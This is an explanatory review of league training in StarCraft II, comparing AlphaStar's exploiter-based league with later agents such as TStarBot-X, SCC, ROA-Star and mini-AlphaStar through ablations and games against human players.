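The first favours opponents that the agent loses to, and a larger p makes the preference stronger. The second favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. The table shows how often an agent would meet three opponents under each rule, with p = 2:

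| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Equal probabilities | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| Equal | 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| Strong | 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The first rule gives the strong opponent a weight of 0.8² = 0.64. The three weights add up to 0.90, so the strong opponent gets 0.64 / 0.90, or 71%, of the games.

The rule for choosing opponents changes what the agent learns to be good at. In a league of a hundred opponents, one agent might beat 99 of them every time and always lose to the last, while another beats each of them 70% of the time. If opponents are chosen with equal probability, the first agent looks far better, because it wins 99% of its games and rarely meets the opponent that beats it. Under f_hard, all of its prioritised games are against that opponent, because a win rate of 1 gives every other opponent a weight of zero. Vinyals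 and colleagues describe this as moving from the best average result towards the best worst-case result. The worst case matters against people because they can repeat whatever works.

Under f_hard, an agent may spend its time losing to much stronger opponents. If it wins only 1% of its games, it gets little indication of which actions helped. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used f_var for main agents that were struggling and for one kind of exploiter.

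### Three roles

Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters had the same network design and learning method. They differed in which opponents they played, when the league saved frozen copies of them, and whether they later restarted from the imitation network, which had learned only from human games.

| Role | Agents per race | Opponents | Frozen into the league | Reset to the imitation network |
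|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 1 | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen agents; 15% old rivals it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 1 | Current main agents, or their frozen copies while it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | 2 | All frozen agents | When it beats every frozen agent in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With a probability of 25% |

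A main agent has to beat every opponent. Its games against the current main agents of all three races give it opponents that improve as fast as it does, and its games against frozen agents keep old skills in use. The last 15% of its games are against frozen main agents that it can no longer beat and past main exploiters. If there are none, it plays the current main agents instead.

A main exploiter tries to beat only the three current main agents. It starts from the imitation network, so at first it loses almost every time. While it wins fewer than 20% of its games, it plays half of them against older, weaker copies of the main agents, chosen with f_var. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's mistakes, without needing to beat everybody themselves.

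A league exploiter searches for a strategy that no agent in the league can counter. Main exploiters don't train against it, so its strategy may have obvious weaknesses.

Suppose a main exploiter discovers a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive towers next to the enemy base, and wins 75% of its games with it. The league saves a frozen copy, and the exploiter is reset to the imitation network to look for another strategy. The main agents win 25% of their games against the frozen copy, so with p = 2 its weight is (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56. An opponent they beat 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so they meet the cannon rush 56 times as often. The weight falls as they learn to defend and rises again if they forget how.

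A frozen copy also never changes, which gives the main agents a steadier set of opponents than plain self-play would.

Each of the twelve agents had its own learner, which processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. Training produced almost 900 frozen agents over 44 days. Nine of the twelve learners trained exploiters, so three-quarters of the 384 TPUs were used for agents that DeepMind never entered on the ladder.

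### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the roles by adding them one at a time. As in their other ablations, they used only Protoss mirror games on one map. They stopped training after 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what one learner would process in 44 days.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
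| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The two kinds of exploiter together raised the main agents' rating by 284 points, which on this scale means roughly two or three wins for every loss.

The last column measures whole leagues. Imagine two coaches, each with a league of agents, who choose whom to send into a game without seeing the other's choice. Each coach mixes the available agents as well as possible, which means playing a Nash equilibrium of this contest between leagues. If P_AB is the table of win rates of league A's agents against league B's, the expected win rate of league A is

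RPP = Nash(P_AB)ᵀ · P_AB · Nash(P_BA)

A league can contain strong agents and still score badly if they all share a weakness, just as a coach who has only a rock player loses every game to a coach who also has paper and scissors. The main agents trained without exploiters had a respectable Elo rating, but their league scored only 6%, so it must have lacked counters to some strategies. Adding exploiters raised this score much more than it raised the Elo rating, as one would expect if exploiters mainly fill such gaps.

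A separate test used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. The last column measures how much an agent forgot by its win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often, averaged over training.

| Choice of opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
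| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent that typically lost more often than it won against some earlier version of itself. The two methods that used only past opponents prevented this, but their agents were much weaker, perhaps because they played too few games against opponents that were improving as fast as they were. The mixture was as strong as self-play and forgot as little as fictitious self-play. Its Elo was only 21 points higher than that of self-play, so Elo alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

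Each rating comes from 11,000 games, so chance in the test games has little effect on it. The choice of test opponents is a bigger concern, because they included 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full 44-day run. A training method that uses league exploiters may have an advantage against opponents of the same kind.

The other test opponents were 17 "validation agents", which were not part of the league. Vinyals and colleagues had trained them without exploiters and made each one follow a strategy picked by hand from human games, such as a cannon rush or early aircraft. During the full run, the main agents beat a growing share of these strategies, and the main exploiters became less successful. Both results suggest that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit.

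Vinyals and colleagues also looked for cycles among the frozen agents, counting every trio in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents. Exploiters were more numerous, but that explains only part of the difference. If main agents made up a third of the league, trios with an exploiter would outnumber trios of main agents by 26 to 1, whereas cycles with an exploiter outnumbered cycles of main agents by 15,000 to 1. Cycles among main agents were rare because newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

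### A different agent for each game: the matches of December 2018

DeepMind had run an earlier kind of league before its matches against TLO and MaNa, which it announced in January 2019. That league ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, and its most experienced agents played up to 200 years of StarCraft II. New agents branched off from existing ones, and each had its own goal, which could change during training. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, while another might have to beat a range of rivals and build more of a certain unit. This league did not have the main agents and exploiters of the later one.

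Early in the league, agents favoured risky rushes with cannons or dark templars. As agents learned to stop these rushes, other strategies appeared, such as training more workers than a base normally needs or sacrificing two oracles to disrupt the enemy's economy.

DeepMind calculated the Nash equilibrium over all the agents in the league and drew its players from that mixture without replacement, so each game had a different agent. Each agent specialised in a strategy and played its whole game alone.

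TLO normally played Zerg but agreed to play Protoss, which he also played at Grandmaster level. In its five wins against TLO, AlphaStar used a wide variety of units and build orders. It trained for another week before its five wins against MaNa, whom DeepMind ranked among the ten strongest Protoss players. MaNa said AlphaStar used different strategies in almost every game.

This arrangement suited a short match. In a five-game series, a professional normally studies the opponent and adapts, but whatever MaNa learned about one agent might not apply to the next. MaNa said afterwards that not knowing what to expect had been AlphaStar's biggest advantage. This makes it harder to judge from the 10–0 result how robust any single agent was.

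MaNa won the later exhibition game against a single new agent that used a camera. He repeatedly flew a transport with a few soldiers to the edge of the agent's base. Each time, AlphaStar made the same mistake of bringing its army home to deal with the threat, which gave MaNa time to build a stronger army. The camera and the short training may also have contributed to the defeat, so the game doesn't show that a mixture of agents would have done better.

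Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), in *AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective*, suggested taking the mixture further. If a league contains many complementary strategies, a program could work out which would do best against the current opponent and switch to it. That program would be a kind of controller that chooses between complete players instead of sub-policies for parts of the game.

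For the ladder test, DeepMind instead entered one network per race, the final main agent, and none of the exploiters. The most likely reason is that the new training made a group of agents less necessary. Exploiters can win with a surprise, but they don't have to cope with every opponent. The main agents did have to, and the newest of them consistently beat older agents of all kinds. Imitation learning and the statistic z also let one network play many strategies.

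It is less clear how much of that variety survived in practice. The equilibrium of the final league still spread its weight over several agents, mostly recent ones. For example, one main agent from day 20 stayed in the mixture for five days before newer agents completely dominated it. In the ladder games that Liu examined, the Zerg network nearly always followed the same plan.

### Where the league's protection ends

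Exploiters help an agent only during training. AlphaStar's network was fixed when it played on the ladder, and it had no information about who its opponent was. If a player had found a reliable trick, AlphaStar could not have learned to stop it before the next game, whereas a human professional who loses twice to the same rush will usually prepare for it.

AlphaStar played its ladder games under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to look for such tricks. Testing its exploitability would have required a few strong players to play the same network repeatedly and study its replays. MaNa said in October 2019 that a professional could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

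The decline of the main exploiters is only partial evidence against this. Each trained for at most 4 billion steps, about 22 hours, before starting again. An opponent that trained for longer might have found weaknesses that they missed.

A later experiment with another game suggests that this is a real possibility. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on two-player games of several training methods, including league training and PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which also builds a population by training new agents against existing ones. The researchers froze each trained policy and trained a fresh opponent against it for as long as the opponent kept improving. League training and PSRO made policies more robust, but the fresh opponents eventually won more than half their games against the policies from every method. People could also beat the policies fairly consistently by defending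 and timing low kicks well. StarCraft II is a much larger game, and AlphaStar had far more computing power and a large supply of human games, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Strength within a league can also be a poor guide to strength outside it. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared 20 agents that had learned a card game through several versions of league self-play. One version guaranteed a minimum share of training games against fixed opponents with very different styles of play, rather than copies of the agents. Its agents finished near the bottom when the 20 played one another, but they did best against four outside opponents (a random player, a rule-based program and two language models). They also did better against each of the four than agents from an otherwise identical version without the guarantee.

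AlphaStar's exploiters served a similar purpose by keeping unusual opponents in the training mix. But DeepMind measured their contribution against agents from its own training and never put main agents trained without exploiters on the ladder, so the 284 points of Elo cannot be converted into a gain in MMR. AlphaStar's Grandmaster ratings are evidence that the whole training method worked against people, and the ablations suggest that the exploiters were an important part of it.

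The league also does not depend on how an agent chooses its actions. It needs only win rates and frozen copies of agents, so a developer could use it to train a hierarchical agent, with a controller and sub-policies in place of the single network. DeepMind did not try this, so its results do not show whether such an agent would have gained as much or more from the exploiters.

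## 2020 onwards: later leagues and their new roles

AlphaStar's league used more computing power than almost any other research group had available. From 2020, several teams in China trained similar agents with much less by redesigning the exploiters. As in AlphaStar, each agent plays the whole game with one network, and the specialised policies serve only as training opponents.

Han and colleagues at the technology company Tencent trained TStarBot-X, a Zerg agent that succeeded TStarBot1 and TStarBot2. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) presented StarCraft Commander, a Terran agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROA-Star, a Protoss agent from another team at Tencent. The table shows the computing used for one main agent in each project.

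| Agent | Race | Games running at once | Steps learned from per second | Days of league training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | All three, one network each | 16,000 | 50,000 | 44 |
| TStarBot-X | Zerg | 2,240 | about 7,000 | 57 |
| SCC | Terran | 1,000 | 800 | 58 |
| ROA-Star | Protoss | 2,400 | 11,000 | 50 |

The figures for AlphaStar and TStarBot-X include a step each time the learner reuses it, while SCC's figure includes it only once. AlphaStar used each step twice on average, so its lead over SCC is about half as large as it appears in the table. The later teams also took on a smaller task, as each trained its league on one map and only in mirror games, where both players have the same race.

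### Why a small copy of AlphaStar's league gets stuck

Han and colleagues first rebuilt AlphaStar's league at a smaller scale, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The system had 144 GPUs and 13,440 CPU cores, and it learned from data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. The main agent kept improving, but in several attempts it settled within days on an early attack, either a zergling rush or a roach push. The exploiters also used few kinds of unit.

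The problem was that AlphaStar's exploiters restart from the imitation network. Training an exploiter for as many steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per attempt, and the league would have gained very few opponents in that time. With fewer steps, the exploiters could not catch up with the main agent, which never restarts, and they fell further behind as training went on. Mirror games made it even harder to find new strategies.

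TStarBot-X also had a lower starting point than AlphaStar. Its network has 20 million parameters, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million, and it had learned only from Zerg mirror games. After imitation training, it won 90% of its games against the strongest non-cheating built-in AI but still lost games to Platinum players.

### TStarBot-X: exploiters that continue earlier work

Han and colleagues changed the networks that exploiters start from. They trained six copies of the imitation network further, each on human games that featured one unit or strategy: hydralisks, lurkers, mutalisks, tunnels that carry an army across the map, roaches that move underground, and early attacks with workers. A "specific exploiter" starts from one of these six instead of the general network, so it already has some skill in an unusual strategy before its first league game.

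Two other roles let an exploiter build on an earlier one. An "evolutionary exploiter" trains against the main agent and, at each restart, continues from the past evolutionary exploiter that does best against the main agent. This produces strong opponents but can fill the league with near-copies of one strategy. In trials, these near-copies caused abrupt changes in the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning, and Han and colleagues left the role out of their main run.

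An "adaptive evolutionary exploiter" continues training from a frozen exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent. If several qualify, it takes the one closest to 50%, and if none does, it restarts from its initial network. It can continue only from the newest exploiter in a line. In an example from Han and colleagues, the second exploiter continues from the first and ends up winning more than half its games. No frozen exploiter then qualifies, so the third starts from the initial network. Meanwhile, the main agent improves against the second exploiter, whose win rate drops to 48%. The third reaches 40%, so the fourth continues from the second, which is closer to 50%. The main agent thus keeps facing opponents of roughly its own strength, and the league develops several lines of strategy at once.

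The main run had eight exploiters, all of which followed this adaptive rule. Six started from the specialised networks. The other two started from the general imitation network, one playing against the main agent and the other against the whole league. The main agent trained on 32 GPUs and each exploiter on 8, so the exploiters used two-thirds of the training hardware.

DeepMind described AlphaStar's league as fully automated, but TStarBot-X's league required people to decide in advance which units and strategies should have a specialist. Han and colleagues tried other subsets of human games and kept the ones that produced more competitive agents.

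### Hand-written rules return

The main agent also had to learn to counter each of these strategies, and some counters are easy for people but very hard for an agent to learn. Hydralisks, for example, are good against mutalisks, but a Zerg player must upgrade the main building to a Lair and then build a hydralisk den before making them. An agent decides to build a Lair perhaps once in thousands of steps, so it takes a very long time to learn by trial and error how that decision affects the result.

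Han and colleagues wrote rules for a few such situations:

| What the agent observes | What the rule favours |
|---|---|
| The opponent has upgraded to a Lair | The same upgrade |
| Enemy lurkers | An overseer, which can detect them, and a lurker den |
| Enemy aircraft | A hydralisk den or a spire, the building for Zerg aircraft |
| Many enemy lurkers | Vipers (flying support units) and a Hive, the building they require |

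The rules act through training. If π_expert is the choice a rule makes in state s and π is the network's policy, the training adds this penalty in the listed situations and nothing elsewhere:

L_rule = KL( π_expert(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) )

When a rule puts all its weight on one action a*, the penalty equals −log π(a* | s). If that action is the Lair upgrade, the penalty is 4.6 for a network that gives it a probability of 1% and 0.7 for one that gives it 50%. The network can still learn to depart from a rule when the results of its games favour another action, and the finished agent plays without the rules. Han and colleagues call this method rule-guided policy search, and it uses expert knowledge only to speed up exploration. In TStarBot1, by contrast, hand-written code carried out every action during play.

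AlphaStar's training penalised the main agent for drifting from human play, which worked because its imitation network was good. TStarBot-X's imitation network was weak enough to hold the main agent back, so for the last 15 days Han and colleagues also penalised the agent for drifting from a copy of itself from about 12 hours earlier. They applied this penalty only in the first four minutes of each game.

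### What the ablations and the human games show

To separate the effects of these changes, Han and colleagues trained four leagues for a week each on the full hardware: the small copy of AlphaStar's league, one with the new exploiters, one with the rules as well, and one with all three changes. They then played the leagues against each other and calculated relative population performance, the measure DeepMind had used for whole leagues.

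The new exploiters made the main agents clearly stronger, although the league as a whole was only slightly better than the copy of AlphaStar's league. The rules added a little more, as expected given how few situations they cover. The drift penalty brought a large gain. All these results come from games between agents. A week of training is also short compared with the 57 days of the main run, so the results are better evidence about early training than about the final agent.

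In the main run, which produced 583 agents, the exploiters stayed competitive with the main agent throughout. AlphaStar's main exploiters had fallen behind, which DeepMind took as a sign that its main agents were robust. Han and colleagues concluded instead that AlphaStar's league had wasted computing power on exploiters that could rarely keep up. Both explanations can be true, since weak exploiters and robust main agents would each lower the exploiters' win rate.

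Against people, the final agents won 35 of 36 games:

| Opponent | Main race | TStarBot-X's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Master player | Protoss | 11–0 |
| Master player | Protoss and Terran | 13–0 |
| Grandmaster player, United States | Zerg | 7–0 |
| Grandmaster player, Korea and China | Zerg and Protoss | 4–1 |

The two Master players had to play Zerg, which was not their usual race, so the games against the Grandmasters are the better test. TStarBot-X saw all visible parts of the map at once without moving a camera, but it acted more slowly than AlphaStar. It drew some of its opening strategies from human games and chose its own in about half of the games.

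One Grandmaster praised the variety of its strategies. The player who beat it once found it "not good at multitasking and counter-multitasking", meaning that it struggled to do several things at once or to handle an opponent who did. Dividing the work among modules that act at the same time, as in TStarBot2, should help with this, although one player's remark is slight evidence and the small size of the network may also have contributed to the weakness.

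The agent did adapt to its opponents' units. In 100 test games against an exploiter that used lurkers, it built more overseers, which can detect them, whereas AlphaStar had lost a ladder game without ever making a detector. Against mutalisks, it produced large numbers of hydralisks. The rules had pushed it towards overseers and hydralisk dens, so the tests don't show that the league alone would have taught it these responses.

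### SCC: exploiters that branch off the main agent

The inspir.ai team had the same difficulty. As SCC's league grew, exploiters that started from the imitation network took longer and longer to become useful. Wang and colleagues noticed that the main agent's results depended on the statistic z, a summary of a human game that they used, as DeepMind had, to steer an agent towards a strategy. Against the version that chose its own strategy, the agent won only 35% of its games with some summaries but 65% with others, so it already contained the beginnings of strategies that could beat it.

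In agent branching, a new exploiter starts as a copy of the current main agent. It then trains with rewards for winning and for following one chosen z or a small set of them. To get an exploiter quickly, developers can choose the z with the highest win rate. They can also choose a strategy they want the main agent to face, such as the reaper rush, an early attack with fast Terran soldiers that can jump up cliffs. Without the reward for following z, exploiters rarely found this attack and carried it out poorly. After training against branched exploiters, the main agent defended well against it, even when human players used it.

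Exploiters that needed less compute left room for more main agents. SCC's league had three, which joined at different stages. The first trained for about 58 days. The second started from the imitation network 15 days later and caught up with the first in about 15 days. The third branched off the first and trained for 15 days. Their different playing styles gave the league more variety. Wang and colleagues did not train a league without branching or with a single main agent, so their results show that the whole method worked, but not how much branching or the extra main agents contributed.

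SCC's league played only Terran against Terran on one map, but the training also improved its play against other races and on other maps. Before league training, the imitation network won 8% to 38% of its games against the strongest built-in AI, depending on the map and the opponent's race. Afterwards it won at least 96% against all three races on three maps, one of which was missing from all its training data. The Nanjing agent had coped much less well with Protoss after training only against Terran, but SCC had the advantage of imitating human Terran players in games against every race.

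A network trained to imitate play from only 4,638 replays won slightly more than 70% of its games against the strongest built-in AI that does not cheat, about the same as one trained on 105,034 replays. The larger set helped only once the researchers raised the batch size, the number of examples the network learns from in each update. Their final network learned first from all the replays and then from 3,458 games won by strong players, which raised its win rate to 97%.

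SCC beat a Diamond player 5–0 after 23 days of training, a Master player 4–1 after 30 days, one Grandmaster player 3–2 after 39 days and another 5–0 after 47 days. Wang and colleagues asked some players to try "cheese", or risky surprise strategies, and report that SCC handled these strategies well. On 21 June 2020, SCC beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, each 2–0 in a best-of-three match.

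Four games are too few to show how SCC would fare against a professional who had studied it. Players in the test matches also faced a mixture of opponents, as MaNa had against AlphaStar in 2018, because each game used a randomly chosen main agent. SCC's average speed rose during training from 250 to about 400 actions per minute. Wang and colleagues consider this comparable to that of top players, but Huang and colleagues object that SCC had no limit on its actions and far exceeded human speed.

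The two professionals nevertheless singled out its macro for praise. They thought its unit control could improve, but were impressed by how it harassed opponents, kept expanding and planned for the long-term economy. Against TIME, it landed a large force of Vikings (Terran fighters that can also walk), a move human players seldom make but some later copied.

### ROA-Star: exploiters for macro and for micro

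Huang and colleagues gave exploiters different jobs for the two sides of the game. An "exploitative exploiter" looks for weaknesses in micro. It copies the current main agent, picks a z from the 10% with which the main agent wins most often, and keeps that strategy until its next restart. Because the strategy is already good, the exploiter can spend all its training on executing it better.

An "explorative exploiter" looks for weaknesses in macro. It starts from the imitation network and takes a z that the main agent carries out badly, as measured by the edit distance between the build order in z and the one the agent actually follows. This divides the work differently from a hierarchical agent, because every exploiter plays complete games alone.

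AlphaStar's pseudo-reward worked poorly for teaching agents unfamiliar build orders, because an agent could collect much of it by making the common units and leaving out the crucial ones. One build order that Huang and colleagues tested has 20 items, including a Dark Shrine and the two dark templars it makes possible. An agent that makes everything except these three items still matches 17 of the 20 without playing the strategy. Huang and colleagues therefore rewarded each correct item only up to the first mistake, and added a training signal that pushes the network towards the missing item. They measured how often agents made the last item correctly after getting everything before it right. On six unusual build orders, this rate was 0% with the old reward and between 50% and 80% with the new method.

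At each restart, an exploiter had a 50% chance of becoming explorative, a 30% chance of becoming exploitative, and a 20% chance of becoming the original AlphaStar type. The league had one main exploiter and two league exploiters, and these roles still determined which opponents each one played.

### Guessing what the opponent is doing

ROA-Star's other addition is a second network that predicts what the fog of war hides. Before league training, Huang and colleagues used human replays to train it to predict, from only what the agent can see of the enemy, how many units of each type the enemy has, what it is researching, and whether it has hidden important buildings outside its base. The main network receives the second network's summary of the opponent as an extra input. The second network chooses no actions, so ROA-Star still has a single policy.

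The agent also earns a reward for scouting. Let H(t) be the prediction error (the cross-entropy) at time t, which is small when the network gives the truth a high probability. Every 30 seconds the agent receives

r_scout = max( H(t) − min H(t′), 0 )

where the minimum runs over the next 30 seconds. If a scout finds a hidden building and the error falls from 2.0 to 1.4, the reward is 0.6. If the error rises, the agent loses nothing, because prediction naturally becomes harder as a game goes on.

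Huang and colleagues tested opponent modelling by training AlphaStar's method for five days with and without it, then playing both versions against agents that each followed one strategy. Opponent modelling raised the win rate from 54% to 60% against a strategy built around void rays and from 22% to 52% against an attack with teleporting stalkers. The version without it tended to build the same technology buildings against every opponent, while the other adapted its choice early in the game.

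They also compared the complete method with their own copy of AlphaStar's league, each trained for ten days on the same hardware:

| Measure | Copy of AlphaStar's league | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate against all agents in both leagues | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The copy's main agent did respectably on average but lost to at least one opponent almost every time. But the copy had much less computing power than the original, and Han and colleagues had already found that AlphaStar's training method does badly under that constraint. The comparison supports ROA-Star's method at that level of computing power but is weak evidence of how it would do against DeepMind's own agent.

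ROA-Star also needed a lot of compute, with 64 GPUs and 4,600 processor cores for each agent in training. Huang and colleagues describe the reduction from AlphaStar as orders of magnitude, but ROA-Star's main agent learned from 44 billion steps, a little under a quarter of the roughly 190 billion for one of AlphaStar's. Much of the rest of the reduction comes from training four agents instead of twelve, for one race instead of three.

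### Twenty games against the same professional

ROA-Star faced a more demanding human test than AlphaStar did in its anonymous ladder games. Huang and colleagues invited three professional Protoss players to play 20 games each against the same network, ten in one session and ten a week later. The players could watch replays during the breaks and were free to look for weaknesses. Two chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss. ROA-Star had to wait at least three frames, about 130 milliseconds, between actions, and it averaged fewer than 240 actions a minute.

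| Opponent | World rank among Protoss professionals | ROA-Star's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 |

ROA-Star won the opening best-of-five against each player, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Against Jieshi and MacSed it must have won at most 7 of the last 15 games. These results put it level with strong professionals, who learned to beat it more often than not but not every time, although Huang and colleagues call it superhuman. It also played two best-of-three matches against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player, winning the first 2–0 and losing the second 2–1.

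Huang and colleagues recorded a game in which one of the professionals tried a cannon rush, the early attack that had beaten AlphaStar on the ladder. ROA-Star scouted the attack and responded in time.

*Minimax Exploiter* (2023) also builds on AlphaStar's league and aims to train exploiters with less data.

### DI-star: an agent anyone can download

The Chinese company SenseTime released DI-star, an agent with freely available code and trained networks. In June 2022, the company announced that DI-star had reached parity with top professionals after five weeks of training and 100 million games (SenseTime, 2022). The announcement contains no scores or opponents' names, so it is much weaker evidence than the published games of ROA-Star.

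The developers' own project description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, is more cautious. It puts the imitation network at Diamond level and the network after reinforcement learning at Master or Grandmaster level. The released agents play only Zerg against Zerg. Besides the default network, the release includes four with different styles: Abathur tends to use mutalisks, Brakk rushes with zerglings and banelings (small units that explode), Dehaka uses roaches and ravagers, and Zagara rushes with roaches. The user picks one network at the start, and it plays the whole game.

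DI-star's main contribution is that it lets small groups start from a strong agent instead of spending weeks on a large cluster. The project includes code for imitation learning, self-play and league training, with a version that runs on one PC. The developers test it on an old version of the game because later rule changes affect its play considerably. According to Good First Issue's *opendilab repositories*, the code was last changed in March 2025.

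### Leagues of teammates

A league can also supply teammates. *Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training* (Fu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) introduces Heterogeneous League Training, which controls a team of several unit types and gives each type its own policy. The league stores up to five frozen versions of the whole team. In 90% of training games, one randomly chosen type uses an old policy while the others use their current ones, and only the current policies learn.

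This addresses the non-stationarity that had affected the Berkeley and Nanjing agents. Each policy works with partners of several ages and abilities, so it depends less on how any one of them currently behaves. Each policy also receives a description of its team, including how good the old version is, and a separate network uses that description to adjust the policy's weights. As a result, a developer could later replace the policy of one unit type without retraining the rest.

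Fu and colleagues tested their method in a combat simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Each side had two support drones, four missile vehicles and four vehicles with short-range guns, and a scripted program controlled the enemy. Training needed one GPU. The method's best win rate, averaged over four runs, was 98.09%. FT-Qmix, an established way to train cooperating agents, reached 87.98%, or 91.79% when the researchers gave it carefully designed extra information. The two methods differ in more than the league, so the gap does not show how much the old teammates contributed.

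Swapping in old policies also showed which role was hardest to learn. The drones mattered most at the start of training, when replacing their trained policy with an untrained one cut the team's win rate by about 90%. Later in training, the short-range vehicles usually limited the team's performance.

*Prioritized League Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (2024) extends the idea to teams of up to 102 units in another Unreal simulation. In the largest, 6 drones fight beside 24 missile vehicles and 72 gun vehicles. With so few drones, their policy gets little experience compared with the others. The method therefore changes how much each training game counts. If β_d is the team's average win rate when type d uses an old policy, and β is the average over all types, a game in which type d used an old policy has the weight

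w_d = (ψ + β) / (ψ + β_d)

where ψ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose ψ is 0.5, the average is 60%, and the team wins only 30% of its games with old drones but 90% with old gun vehicles. Games with old drones then count 1.4 times and games with old gun vehicles 0.8 times, so training concentrates on the combinations that give the team the most trouble.

The method won over 90% of its games against a scripted expert in most runs. Among the methods for cooperating agents it was compared with, QPLEX won fewer than 50%, QTRAN about 30% and VDN none. Win rates stayed above 80% for every team size from 32 to 102.

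In both simulations, the learners trained and were tested against the same script. *SMAC-Hard* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of small StarCraft II battles, because policies learn to exploit the quirks of one fixed opponent. It adds opponents that mix several scripted strategies, and an option for self-play. Neither cooperative league has played StarCraft II, where the same approach could train a battle sub-policy with old versions of its base-building partner.

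## 2022: a small hierarchical agent against a scaled-down AlphaStar

The leagues that followed AlphaStar's needed less computing power, but each still ran on a cluster for seven weeks or more. The Nanjing group had trained its two-layer agent of 2018 on a single machine, and in 2022 it tested how AlphaStar's design would perform under the same limit. Liu, Pang and colleagues built a scaled-down version called mini-AlphaStar, trained it for three days and compared it with their hierarchical agent. They also added a third layer to the hierarchical agent so that it could beat the cheating levels of the built-in AI.

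A comparison with the original AlphaStar would have shown little, because DeepMind used 971,000 human games and 384 TPUs, while the Nanjing group used 30 human games and 4 GPUs. The group counts about 50,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in its own agent and about 40 million in AlphaStar. Han and colleagues give a figure of 55 million for the part of AlphaStar that chooses actions.

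### Shrinking AlphaStar to fit one machine

Mini-AlphaStar keeps AlphaStar's network design, chain of choices and 564 types of raw action. The group shrank the network's layers, for example from 256 neurons to 64, and halved the width and height of the map it receives. They kept the list of 512 units and buildings at full length, because the network cannot observe or command anything left off it. An order can go to at most 12 units instead of 64, which was also the selection limit in the original StarCraft.

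The untrained agent mostly chose orders that the game could not carry out, so it got almost no useful feedback from playing. Like AlphaStar, it therefore had to imitate people first. Simple64, the group's usual map, had no official replays, so the researchers recorded 60 games themselves and added the 30 from which they had mined their macro-actions.

There were so few games that the network easily memorised them. After 100 passes through the data, it predicted the type of the human's next action correctly 93% of the time, but it won none of its test games. A version trained for 8 passes was right 19% of the time but won 5% of its games. The group therefore judged each imitation network by letting it play. The best one won 15% of its games against the built-in AI at level 1. DeepMind's full-size imitation network had won 87% against the Elite AI.

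The group also simplified the reinforcement learning. Mini-AlphaStar trained against the built-in AI instead of in a league, and its only reward was the result of the game, without the extra rewards for following a human's strategy. It made a decision about every 0.7 seconds instead of choosing its own delay. The choice of units caused the most trouble. The agent learned less well when this choice was adjusted based on wins and losses, so the researchers stopped doing that. The network still learned from wins and losses which type of order to give and where to aim it, but its choice of units came mainly from what it had copied from 90 games.

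### Three days on one machine

Both agents played Protoss against the built-in Terran AI. The figures are win rates in per cent. The group played 100 games at each level and repeated the test three times.

| Agent | Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-AlphaStar | Imitation, 8 hours | 15 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Mini-AlphaStar | Reinforcement learning, 1 day | 54 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
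| Mini-AlphaStar | Reinforcement learning, 3 days | 74 | 51 | 8 | 0 |
| Hierarchical agent | Reinforcement learning, 3 days | 100 | 100 | 99 | 93 |

Mini-AlphaStar was still improving when training stopped. Liu, Pang and colleagues blame its failure at level 7 on too few replays and too little training time. Its implementation also had room to improve. The developers report on the project's code page, *mini AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), that a later release won 85% of its games at level 1 after they fixed bugs, changed the imitation training and made the agent decide twice as often.

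Both agents trained for three days on 48 processor cores, but mini-AlphaStar used 8 GPUs and the hierarchical agent used 4. The group nevertheless describes the computing budget as equal. Mini-AlphaStar played 30 games every 8 minutes, or about 16,000 in three days. The hierarchical agent played 100 games every 4 to 8 minutes, or between 54,000 and 108,000. Faster training is a benefit of a small agent, but a single network of 50,000 parameters would have it too.

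The hierarchical agent's four win rates are identical to those of the best two-layer agent from 2018, so that older agent is probably the one in the comparison. If so, the rewards differed as well. The paper lists both agents as rewarded only for the result, but the two-layer agent had earned points for each unit and building. It had also trained at level 2, then at levels 5 and 7, and the paper describes no such curriculum for mini-AlphaStar.

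| | Mini-AlphaStar | Two-layer hierarchical agent |
|---|---|---|
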